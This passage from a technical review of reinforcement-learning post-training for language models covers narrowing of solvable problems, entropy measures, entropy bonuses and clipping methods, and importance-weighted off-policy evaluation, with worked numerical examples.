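| One-dimensional patterns | 1% → 4% | 57% → 68% (2,048 attempts) |

On leg counting, the trained model reaches 30% with two attempts and is still at 30% after 1,024, while the original model improves slowly and overtakes it. On hard graph colouring, the original model needed up to 2,048 attempts, and the trained model usually succeeds on the first, with no loss of coverage. The 20-vertex version counts as a gain at 4,096 attempts, but the original model was already solving 90% of those puzzles and still improving, so the advantage might vanish with more attempts.

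Researchers can measure a loss without waiting for rare samples by computing how likely each model would be to produce a given written solution. Wu and colleagues did this with solutions by two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On the 2024 AIME problems that ProRL had lost, training raised the perplexity of Sonnet's solutions from 1.70 to 2.12. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so this increase makes a 100-token passage about four billion times less likely.

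A model can learn new mathematics without losses of this kind. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset in two ways, with DAPO and with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. With 256 samples per question, supervised fine-tuning matched or improved on the original model's coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, DAPO solved more than supervised fine-tuning with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%) but far fewer with 256 (55.1% against 66.9%). The original model solved 63.2% with 256 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning has an advantage, though, because it learns from written solutions.

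Longer training can also make the losses worse. In a separate DAPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the number of olympiad problems lost rose from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while the number gained fell from 13 to 5.

### Sharpening or new capability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a model new capabilities or only makes existing ones more reliable, as *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that training often improves a model's success rate over a few attempts without expanding the set of problems it can solve given many. ProRL argued that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems it previously could not.

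Several results fit the first view. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. The trained model scored 8 to 10 percentage points higher than the original at up to 64 attempts, but at 256 attempts the two were nearly equal, at 61.4% and 61.6%. *ReCo* (2026) reports that after GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B scored well below its starting point on all five mathematics benchmarks. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that trained models were much better at factual recall at up to 64 attempts, but that their advantage had narrowed by 256. This suggests that training mostly made facts the models already knew easier to retrieve.

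The losses may fall mainly on questions that the original model rarely solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) reports this pattern for questions the model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts. The evidence is weak, because overall pass@256 fell only from 69.1% to 68.3% and the paper's counts conflict. It reports 654 losses in this group but only 201 among all questions.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new capabilities by strengthening the individual steps of a solution. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will complete all ten about six times in a million. If training on easier problems raises the rate to 90% per step, it will complete all ten about 35% of the time. Sharpening individual steps can therefore expand the model's effective support over whole solutions.

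Abdulsalam and colleagues tested a related idea in a setting where they could check every step. They taught a small model to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then used GRPO to reward it for reducing a string to the right final symbol. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time would have exceeded the 256-token limit. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts. Afterward, it solved problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts, having learned to combine several rules in one valid step.

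A similar effect appeared when Qwen3-4B was trained to simplify logic circuits. With 16 attempts, the trained model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long to simplify one step at a time within the token limit. The starting model rarely solved such circuits even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly used one kind of shortcut that training had never required. These are strong examples of newly accessible solutions, but part of the difference came from the token limit, which ruled out the method the starting model knew.

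Other evidence comes from more practical tasks. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications of programs. Within 256 attempts, the model solved 33 problems only after reinforcement learning and one only before it. For one category of tasks with tool-using agents, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found the reverse of the usual pattern. The trained model was slightly behind with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but ahead with 64 attempts (81% against 77%). Results for the same model can also vary by subject. The model in *INFUSER* beat its starting point at every number of attempts up to 128 on four mathematics benchmarks, but on general reasoning the two models' success rates crossed at four attempts.

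Training can also be designed to reach problems that a model never solves by itself. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled each problem 256 times to find those near or beyond the model's limit. They then showed the model a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems and continued with GRPO, repeating the cycle three times. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of 538 previously unsolved test problems and lost 38 that they had solved before. Because the training included a teacher's solutions, these results don't show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

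Consistent with this evidence, *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that reweighting complete solutions can't explain every gain, since a model can learn to combine skills it already has. It adds that weak planning still limits how far the model gets on unfamiliar problems.

Improvement and narrowing can also be separated to some extent. Zhang and colleagues sampled from the original model but used the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed on the most likely next token, which was about 4% of tokens. This combination solved nearly as many problems as the trained model with one attempt each (19.0% against 19.8%) and more with 256 attempts (67.5% against 61.4%). It requires running both models at every step, so they present it as a diagnostic tool.

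### Whether entropy is a good gauge

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers often monitor entropy instead, usually the average entropy of the next token. This average can move in the opposite direction from the variety of final answers. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The trained model was less predictable from word to word but more likely to reach the same answer across samples.

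Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a November 2026 study, separate the kinds of variety that a single entropy figure combines. For a checker that marks each response right or wrong, the entropy of whole responses splits exactly into three parts:

H(response) = H(outcome) + p₊ × H(response, given success) + p₋ × H(response, given failure)

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of success and failure, and H(outcome) is the uncertainty about which will happen. Among correct responses with valid reasoning, the entropy splits again into variety between solution strategies and variety in how the model words the same strategy. A model can lose failed attempts or alternative wordings without harm, but losing a distinct correct strategy leaves it with one fewer way to solve the problem.

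If the checker accepts A and C in the running example, 0.056 of the 0.057 total entropy is uncertainty about whether the answer will be right, and only 0.001 comes from the choice between A and C. Removing the wrong answer B would therefore eliminate nearly all the entropy and do no harm.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six objectives, with one random seed for each. The objectives were GRPO, DAPO, EP-GRPO, GTPO, and two that restrain the token updates that reduce entropy most, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. The table shows results for the 7B models. Strategy retention is the trained model's effective number of correct strategies divided by the original model's. The effective number is the exponential of the entropy between strategies. A separate model grouped the solutions by strategy, and human reviewers audited the grouping.

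| Objective (7B) | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | Pass@64, MATH500 | Strategy retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.5% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 31.7% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 33.4% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| Clip-Cov (before its failure) | 28.6% | not reported | 93.5% |
| KL-Cov | 35.7% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 31.0% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 31.4% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

Methods that kept more entropy were not consistently more accurate. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its average accuracy at 7B was about the same as GRPO's and EP-GRPO's. At 3B, Clip-Cov had one of the lowest final entropies and the best average accuracy, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and scored lower. The exact rankings are uncertain because the results come from one seed and small tests. A single AIME question changes that benchmark's score by 3.3 points.

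Very low entropy coincided with a loss of breadth. GTPO had the lowest strategy retention and pass@64 at both sizes. Retention fell below 100% in every trained model for which Yu and colleagues could report it, though EP-GRPO at 3B kept 99.9%. Models that retained more strategies tended to have higher pass@64, but the comparison covers only six models at 3B and five at 7B. Four of the six 3B models beat the original on pass@64 even though they had lost some strategies.

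Failed attempts generally had higher token entropy than successful ones. When Yu and colleagues compared successes and failures on the same questions, this still held in 10 of 12 comparisons, so high entropy can partly reflect uncertainty in attempts that end in wrong answers. They did not measure how much of the entropy came from rewording alone.

The study also helps explain why the covariance formula for entropy performed so poorly in the tests by Hao and colleagues. Yu and colleagues applied the formula to measured changes in the logits between checkpoints and correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 cases. The formula therefore works well when the actual logit changes are known, and the difficulty is in predicting those changes from the rewards.

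Entropy can also fail to reveal a complete breakdown. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, the 7B Clip-Cov model's accuracy on MATH500 fell to 0.2%, from a starting level that the paper reports as 60.8% in one place and 72.8% in another. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every response then failed, so most groups gave the model no signal to help it recover. Response length and the share of properly formatted answers showed the problem directly.

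Strategy retention has its own limitation, because it gives rare strategies very little weight. If A and C are different strategies, the example policy's effective number of strategies is 1.001. Losing C completely would lower this to 1, so retention would still be 99.9%.

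## Entropy bonuses and other ways to keep rare actions in play

A long-standing remedy for narrowing is to add the policy's entropy to the training objective. Instead of maximising expected reward alone, training maximises

Σ p(a) × r(a) + τ × H(p)

where p(a) is the probability of action a, r(a) is its reward, and H(p) is the policy's entropy. The coefficient τ sets how much reward one unit of entropy is worth. Because entropy is the average of −log p(a), the extra term amounts to a bonus of −τ × log p(a) for each action. At τ = 0.1, answer C in the running example gets a bonus of 0.92, D gets 2.07, and A gets only 0.001.

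### The optimum, and 100,000 worthless answers

An action's bonus shrinks as the action becomes more likely. The objective reaches its maximum when reward plus bonus is the same for every action, which gives

p(a) = exp(r(a)/τ) / Σ exp(r(b)/τ)

where the sum runs over all actions b. The table applies this formula to the true rewards with τ = 0.1. The last column adds 100,000 further answers, each with a reward of zero.

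| Answer | True reward | Starting probability | Optimum, four answers | Optimum, 100,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 98.99% | 11.9% | 2.4% |
| B | 0.2 | 1% | 0.03% | 0.006% |
| C | 1.0 | 0.01% | 88.0% | 17.6% |
| D | 0.0 | 0.0000001% | 0.004% | 0.0008% |
| All the others | 0.0 | none | none | 80.0% |
| Expected reward | | 0.794 | 0.976 | 0.195 |

With four answers, the bonus works well. C becomes the usual answer, and the policy gives up only 0.024 of the best possible reward to keep the others available. With the extra answers, the same coefficient produces a policy much worse than the initial one, because the worthless answers together get 80% of the probability, even though each gets only 0.0008%.

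Lowering the coefficient to τ = 0.05 fixes this case, leaving the worthless answers with a combined 0.02% of the probability. But how small τ must be depends on the number of worthless answers. If one answer has reward 1 and N others have reward 0, the good answer keeps at least half the probability only if τ is at most 1/ln(N). That limit is 0.087 for 100,000 answers, which is about the number of tokens a language model chooses from at each step. For whole responses of ten tokens the limit drops to 0.009, and for 500 tokens to 0.00017. A uniform bonus therefore suits a game with a dozen moves better than it suits free text.

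### A probability floor and faster convergence

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that an entropy bonus also keeps every action's probability above some positive floor throughout training. Without the bonus there is no such floor, because a policy that converges on the best action must drive the probabilities of the others towards zero. Their proof covers the tabular case, where every action in every state has its own logit, and assumes that the algorithm knows the exact gradient.

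They also prove that the bonus speeds up convergence. Without it, the shortfall in expected reward after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and a matching lower bound rules out anything faster. With the bonus, the shortfall from the regularised optimum shrinks exponentially.

In the running example, an entropy bonus with τ = 0.1 lets C overtake A after roughly 10,000 steps instead of about 2.5 million. C's probability still drops by about a quarter at first, compared with a forty-five-fold drop without the bonus.

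These guarantees are weaker for a policy that is already near-deterministic. The floor can't be higher than the lowest starting probability, which for D is one in a billion. The exponential rate also depends on the smallest probability, so D would take hundreds of millions of steps to reach its share of 0.004%.

Mei and colleagues suggest training with the bonus until the best action is the most probable, then switching the bonus off to remove the bias in the optimum. But their upper bound on the length of the first stage grows with exp(1/τ), where τ is the bonus coefficient. That factor is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and has 44 digits at τ = 0.01. A large vocabulary requires small coefficients, for which the bound is useless in practice.

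### Fixed and adaptive coefficients in language models

Experience with language models is consistent with this. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding an entropy bonus to GRPO replaced entropy collapse with an entropy explosion and made the policy unstable. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports the same problem in a 4-billion-parameter search agent. Without a bonus, the agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. A small bonus didn't stop the fall, and a large one led to incoherent text. Verma found no fixed value that worked throughout training, because the pressure towards collapse changes as training proceeds.

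A fixed bonus isn't always harmful. Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one, and it averaged 44.5% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 44.2% with plain GRPO. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO made their model overconfident. It raised the probabilities the model assigned to both its right and wrong responses and narrowed the gap between them. Adding a bonus with a small coefficient of 0.001 or 0.002 reduced this overconfidence.

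With an adaptive coefficient, the trainer chooses a target entropy and compares the model's entropy with it at each step. If the model's entropy is below the target, the trainer applies the bonus and raises its coefficient by a fixed amount for the next step. Otherwise, the trainer switches the bonus off and lowers the stored coefficient. In the experiment described earlier, where accuracy kept rising without a loss of entropy, Jin and colleagues used the model's entropy before training as the target.

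Automatically adjusting the coefficient to meet an entropy target solves the problem of choosing it, but the bonus still doesn't distinguish promising rare tokens from worthless ones. The target applies to the average entropy over all positions, so the policy can meet it by becoming more random at positions where randomness doesn't help.

### Entropy-shaped advantages

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, use entropy to decide which tokens to reinforce more strongly. They observed that entropy tends to be high at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and in sentences where the model checks its work. Their method adds a term to each sampled token's advantage A:

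new advantage = A + min(α × H, |A|/κ)

H is the entropy at the token's position, α is 0.4 for GRPO, and κ is 2. The algorithm treats H as a fixed number, so the term gives no direct incentive to raise entropy. The cap prevents a negative advantage from becoming positive.

Despite its name, the method doesn't favour rare tokens. At the example prompt, where entropy is 0.057, A and C would each get an extra 0.023 if sampled. Adding the same amount for every token at a position has no effect on the policy gradient on average. The lasting effect comes from positions where the cap applies, because there a positive advantage grows by half and a negative one shrinks by half. Training therefore reinforces successes more and punishes failures less. Since positive advantages drive most of the fall in entropy, this should lower entropy further.

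After 2,000 steps, entropy was 0.17 with the method and 0.34 in the GRPO baseline, which already used a raised upper clipping bound. The model still solved more problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, pass@256 on AIME 2024 rose from 46.7% to 56.7%, and pass@16 on MATH500 rose from 65.4% to 74.0%. The untrained model scored higher on both measures, at 66.7% and 88.8%. Single-attempt accuracy improved by 0.7 to 3.2 points on the four benchmarks.

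The shaped advantages did better than an ordinary entropy bonus on seven of eight measures, but on AIME 2024 the bonus had the higher single-attempt accuracy, 16.0% against 12.6%. Entropy spiked after step 1,500 in the run with the bonus.

Hao and colleagues found that shaped advantages can speed up entropy collapse, because the method amplifies tokens at uncertain positions, which cause the largest changes in entropy. In their tests, the method scored higher than GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B (45.1% against 44.2%) but lower on Qwen2.5-14B (41.0% against 42.9%).

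### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues, whose covariance formula links entropy loss to likely actions with high advantages, turned the formula into two methods. Both give every sampled token a score:

(log p − average log p) × (A − average A)

The averages run over the tokens in the batch. A high score means the update would concentrate the policy. Clip-Cov picks a small random subset of the high-scoring tokens and drops them from the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the update but adds a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the one that generated them.

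Suppose a batch consisted of one group of eight from the example, with seven As and one B. Each A would score 0.04, and the B would score 2.1 because it is both unlikely and worse than average. Clip-Cov would therefore tend to drop the penalty on B. That penalty was moving probability to A and taking some from C, so dropping it slows C's decline, but the policy also keeps giving a bad answer. If the eighth answer were a C, it would score −1.4, and Clip-Cov would leave its reward intact.

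Clip-Cov needs to drop very few tokens. Verma set it to drop about two in 10,000 and also raised the upper clipping bound. The search agent's entropy then fell slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64 over 750 steps, whereas earlier versions had collapsed or exploded. This is one practitioner's account, and Verma notes that response length still collapsed in a later run with Clip-Cov. Accuracy is also uncertain, since the best checkpoint scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on 500.

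### Raising or removing the clipping bounds

Ordinary clipping also affects entropy. The upper bound lowers entropy because it mainly limits increases in the probability of unlikely tokens with positive advantages. The lower bound raises entropy because it mostly limits decreases in the probability of unlikely tokens that have just been sampled and penalised.

In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simplified update in which one token at each position has nearly all the probability. Language models often meet that condition. In a 3-billion-parameter model they trained on school mathematics, the top token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of positions before training and 86% after 360 steps.

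To separate the bounds' effect on entropy from the effect of learning, they also trained models on random rewards. Entropy still fell with both bounds at the usual 0.2, because the upper bound had the stronger effect. Raising or removing the upper bound increased entropy, and loosening the lower bound reduced it.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on real mathematics rewards, with three runs per setting, and averaged the results over four benchmarks.

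| Setting | Average accuracy | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both bounds at 0.2 | 38.0% ± 1.0 | 53.5% ± 2.7 |
| No upper bound | 38.2% ± 3.1 | 58.5% ± 2.6 |
| No lower bound | 35.6% ± 1.8 | 50.2% ± 4.7 |

Removing the upper bound increased breadth by five points with no clear change in accuracy. The apparent loss from removing the lower bound is within the variation between runs.

The more common change, known as clip-higher, raises only the upper bound, usually to 0.28 as in *DAPO*. This helps C only modestly. Suppose every batch containing a C raised its probability exactly to the edge of the clipping range, and nothing lowered it in between. C would need to appear in 47 batches to climb from 0.0001 to 0.5 with the bound at 0.2, and in 35 with the bound at 0.28. C hardly ever appears at the start, and until it does, neither bound can help it, because clipping applies only to sampled tokens.

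Studies differ on how strongly clip-higher affects entropy. Cheng and colleagues found that it stopped entropy from collapsing, whereas without it entropy fell to 0.03. Jin and colleagues found that it pushed entropy above its starting level, and that more updates per batch pushed it higher still. Verma found that it only delayed the collapse. Clip-higher changes the direction in which training pushes entropy but doesn't set a target, so the outcome depends on the model, the data and the number of updates. Loosening the bounds also puts less constraint on the probability ratios of rare tokens, which are volatile.

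### Protecting or rewarding unlikely tokens

Lp-Reg (low-probability regularisation) protects rare tokens directly. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* that training penalises some useful but unlikely tokens so heavily that they disappear, and that raising entropy indiscriminately would bring back noise as well. They found that the useful tokens tend to be more probable than the noise. Lp-Reg therefore treats extremely improbable tokens as noise and keeps training from suppressing the other unlikely ones.

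The method kept training stable for more than 3,000 steps in a setting where the baselines typically collapsed, and it improved accuracy by a relative 3% to 8%. For a baseline at 50% accuracy, that would be a gain of 1.5 to 4 percentage points.

Probability is only a rough guide to usefulness. In the running example, a noise threshold of one in a million would be nearly ideal, because it would protect B and C and leave out D. A threshold of one in a thousand would protect B, a bad answer, and treat C as noise.

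As Hao and colleagues explain, the method in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) gives more weight to correct responses that are unlikely under the policy and less to those that are likely. This strengthens updates that raise entropy and weakens updates that lower it. F-GRPO instead reduces the weight of a whole group when most of its responses are correct.

An extra reward for unlikely correct answers can create a signal where GRPO has none. Suppose a checker accepts both A and C, and a group contains seven As and one C. All eight responses earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero. If C earned an extra 0.1 for being unlikely, its advantage would be +0.0875 and each A's would be −0.0125. The update would then move probability towards C. A C must still be sampled before the bonus can help, and the checker must reject bad answers that are equally unlikely.

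### Comparisons between methods

Jin and colleagues tested many of these methods on the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained only on mathematics. The table shows each method's average over five mathematics benchmarks and its accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. "Random removal" is a control that drops randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages. "Reweighted positives" is their own method, which lowers the weight of positive advantages when entropy is below a target of 0.2 and raises the weight otherwise.

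| Method | Final entropy | Maths accuracy | Maths pass@64 | Coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 7.9% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 6.3% |
| Entropy-shaped advantages | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% | 11.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 7.9% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 7.6% |
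| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 5.9% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% | 9.4% |
| Random removal | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% | 8.8% |
| Reweighted positives | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 6.9% |

The methods barely differ in single-attempt accuracy in mathematics. They differ more in pass@64, where Clip-Cov has the best result, with the score on the 500 problems of MATH500 rising from 90.8% to 95.8%. But dropping tokens at random achieved some of the same gain, as did making one update per batch instead of four. Small gaps in the pass@64 column mean little, since solving one more AIME problem raises the average by 0.7 points.

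Higher entropy also hurt performance outside mathematics. Across the trained models, entropy and coding accuracy had a correlation of −0.89, and every method that kept entropy well above GRPO's level was worse at coding. Higher entropy didn't always increase breadth either. Tightening the lower clipping bound to 0.12 raised final entropy to 0.047 but reduced pass@64 to 69.4%.

Other comparisons rank the methods differently. Hao and colleagues found Clip-Cov ahead of GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B (45.7% against 44.2%) but behind it on Qwen2.5-14B (41.2% against 42.9%). KL-Cov roughly matched GRPO in their 7B test but had the best average accuracy of the six objectives Yu and colleagues compared at 7B. These reversals make it hard to recommend a method for a new model without testing it on that model.

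The best scores in the tests by Hao and colleagues came from their own method, STEER, which averaged 48.6% on the 7B model and 45.2% on the 14B model. It estimates how much each token's update will change entropy and multiplies the update by

exp(−α × estimated change / largest estimated change in the batch)

using the absolute size of each change. The setting α limits the reduction to 30%. STEER makes training steadier, but it isn't designed to favour rare actions. A sampled C would cause a large rise in entropy, so STEER would shrink the update in C's favour too.

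### Rare actions under a flawed reward

These methods influence how often the policy takes rare actions, but they don't estimate what an action is worth. Mei and colleagues note that an entropy bonus encourages exploration without regard to what the learner doesn't yet know. An action gets the same bonus whether the policy has never tried it or has tried it a thousand times and always failed.

With the true reward, this mostly just wastes samples. When C appears among seven As, its advantage is +0.175 and the policy learns to give it more often, while D scores zero whenever it appears and becomes less frequent. Most of the experiments above are close to this situation because they used mathematics problems with checkable answers.

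With the reward model from the running example, the same sampling makes the policy worse. The reward model gives C 0.6, so a C sampled with seven As gets an advantage of −0.175 and becomes less likely. It gives D 3.0, so a D sampled with seven As gets an advantage of +1.925. Clip-Cov wouldn't block that update, because a rare token with a positive advantage gets a low score under Clip-Cov. A higher upper clipping bound would let D's probability rise faster.

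An entropy bonus doesn't prevent this outcome. With τ = 0.1 and the reward model's scores, the optimum assigns D all but about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the probability. Even with τ = 1, it assigns D 79%. The original policy avoided this error only because it gave D about once in a billion answers.

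## Estimating value by reweighting logged outcomes

An entropy bonus can keep the policy sampling answer C, but it doesn't estimate C's value. Inverse propensity weighting estimates that value from existing records by multiplying each logged reward by its importance weight and averaging the results.

Write π for the target policy, μ for the logging policy and Q(a) for the average reward of action a. The expected value of one weighted reward is

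Σ μ(a) × [π(a) / μ(a)] × Q(a) = Σ π(a) × Q(a)

The logging probabilities cancel, which leaves the target policy's value. This works as long as μ(a) is above zero wherever π(a) is, however small μ(a) may be. The estimator is therefore unbiased even when the target policy is "always answer C" and the log comes from the near-deterministic example policy, though the estimate from a single log can still be far off.

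### One log of 1,000 answers

Suppose the log holds 1,000 answers from the example policy. For "always answer C", each logged C has a weight of 1/0.0001, or 10,000, and every other answer has a weight of zero. The true value is 1.0. About 90% of such logs contain no C and give an estimate of 0. About 9% contain exactly one C and give an estimate of 10,000 × 1.0 / 1,000 = 10, although no reward exceeds 1. Two Cs give 20. The average estimate over all possible logs is exactly 1.0, but no log of this size can produce an estimate between 0 and 10.

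The standard error is 3.2, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about a million logged answers. But if the log contains no C, all 1,000 weighted rewards are zero, so a standard error computed from the data is zero too.

The choice of logging policy can matter more than the amount of data. In a simulation by Douglas and colleagues, the target policy chose evenly among the best 10 of 10,000 items. A logging policy that chose among the 10 items with the highest noisy reward estimates produced as accurate a value estimate from 1,000 records as uniform random logging did from 100,000. The narrow log is riskier, though, because it has no data on good items whose noisy estimates fell outside the top 10.

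### Actions the log can never contain

Now suppose the operator generated the log with top-p at 0.7, so every answer was A. The estimate for "always answer C" is 0, and a billion more records wouldn't change it. The problem is now bias, and more data doesn't reduce it. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give its size, averaged over situations x:

bias = −E[Σ π(a | x) × Q(x, a)]

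The sum runs over the actions that the logging policy never takes in situation x, and the estimator in effect gives each of them a reward of zero. The bias for "always answer C" is −1.0.

Whether zero is a low or high guess depends on the reward scale. In the example, rewards run from 0 to 1, so zero is the worst possible score and "always answer A" has the highest estimate, 0.8. If the grader subtracted 1 from every reward, the answers would keep their order, but A would score −0.2. The estimates for "always answer C" and "always answer D" would still be 0, which would then be the best possible score. Those two policies would tie for the highest estimate, so a developer choosing by estimate would have no reason to prefer the best answer to the worst.

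Sachdeva and colleagues measure the exposure to this error with the support divergence: the probability, averaged over situations, that the target policy takes an action the logging policy never takes. With the all-A log, it is 1 for "always answer C" and 0.1 for a policy that gives C 10% of the time. They then consider a learner that searches a set of policies, including the logging policy, for the highest estimate. They prove that for some reward distributions, even with infinite data, the learner can choose a policy that falls short of the best one by at least

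(highest reward − lowest reward) × (largest support divergence in the set)

In one illustration, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. The learner may choose the bad policy if its support divergence is 0.6 or more. This can happen if the bad policy puts 60% of its probability on unlogged actions that earn −1. Those actions contribute −0.6 to its true value but nothing to its estimate, so the estimate is −0.1, the same as the good policy's value. One such policy in the set is enough to cause the error.

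If action C never appears in a log, only the logging probabilities can show whether C had a tiny probability or none. The operator therefore has to record the probabilities used for sampling, after top-p and temperature are applied. If top-p had excluded C, an evaluator who assumed it still had its original probability of 0.0001 would collect a million more records and find only A.

### How variance multiplies over a sequence

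For a sequence of actions, the importance weight is the product of the ratios at every step. Its variance depends on its second moment, the average of the squared weight, which is 1 if the two policies are identical. When the steps are independent, the second moment for the whole sequence is the product of the second moments at each step.

Suppose the logging policy chooses evenly between two tokens at every position, and the target policy chooses them 55% and 45% of the time. The probability ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, and their second moment is 1.01 per token. Over 1,000 tokens, the second moment of the weight grows to 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. A typical response, with 500 of each token, has a weight of only 0.0066. The average weight is still 1, because a few responses have very large weights. Even if every response earned a reward of 1, an evaluator would need about two million responses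 to estimate the average reward with a standard error of 0.1.

*VESPO* (2026) states that this exponential growth makes plain whole-response weights impractical in language-model training. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that these weights can span several orders of magnitude when a model works through a long task as an agent.

There are two common ways to shorten the product. Per-decision weighting multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions can't affect it. Stationary weighting replaces the product with a single ratio, which compares how often the two policies reach a state and take the action there. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that under mild conditions the variance of the full product grows exponentially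 with the length of the sequence, and that in some cases these alternatives reduce this to quadratic growth. But neither always lowers the variance. In one of the paper's two-step examples, the variance is 0.23 with the full product, 0.27 with per-decision weighting and 0.32 with stationary weighting.

Neither alternative helps when a language model receives a reward only at the end of its response. Per-decision weighting then keeps every ratio. Stationary weighting gives the same product of ratios, because the state is the entire text so far and can be reached in only one way.

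*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) proves that a better estimator can't always solve the problem. The proof uses a small artificial world where an agent moves along one of two lanes that look identical. The final reward is 1 with probability 1/4 in one lane and 3/4 in the other. Two candidate versions of the world differ only in which lane the agent enters if its first move is "continue". At later steps, the agent can continue or pass through a gate that puts it in a known lane, which erases the evidence of where it started.

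The target policy always continues, so its value is 1/4 in one version and 3/4 in the other. The logging policy gives every action a probability of at least 1/6 at every step, but an episode is informative only if the agent never takes a gate. When episodes have 24 steps, that happens in about one of every 22,000. To find the right value with 90% reliability, the best possible estimator needs 43 logged episodes when episodes have 4 steps and 143,982 when they have 24. Seven episodes from the target policy would be enough at any length. The world is a deliberate worst case with a hidden state, so ordinary tasks may be much easier, but the example rules out any general guarantee based only on how often the log contains each action.

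### Clipping, self-normalisation and the doubly robust estimator

Several modifications reduce the variance. Clipping puts a ceiling on the weights. Self-normalisation divides the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

Σ wᵢ × rᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the importance weight of record i and rᵢ its reward. Other methods use a reward model, written r̂. The direct method ignores the weights and averages the model's predictions for the actions the target policy would take. The doubly robust estimator, which Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) analyse in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, starts from those predictions and uses the log to correct them:

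(1/N) Σ [r̂(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ))]

The term r̂(xᵢ, π) is the model's average prediction over the target policy's actions in situation xᵢ. The table applies each method to "always answer C", using 1,000 answers from the unrestricted example policy and the reward model's score of 0.6 for C.

| Method | Log with no C | Log with one C | Average over all logs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
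| Inverse propensity weighting | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Weights clipped at 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Self-normalised | undefined | 1.0 | undefined | undefined |
| Direct method | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Doubly robust | 0.6 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Clipping makes the estimate about a hundred times more precise but also biases it. The average estimate falls to 0.01 because the ceiling removes 99% of C's weight.

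Self-normalisation keeps the estimate within the range of the logged rewards. If the target policy always takes C, the estimate equals C's true reward as soon as the log contains a C. Without a C, the formula divides zero by zero, so the missing data is obvious. It is harder to notice if the target policy takes A and C half the time each. That policy is worth 0.9, but with no C in the log the self-normalised estimate is 0.8, A's reward.

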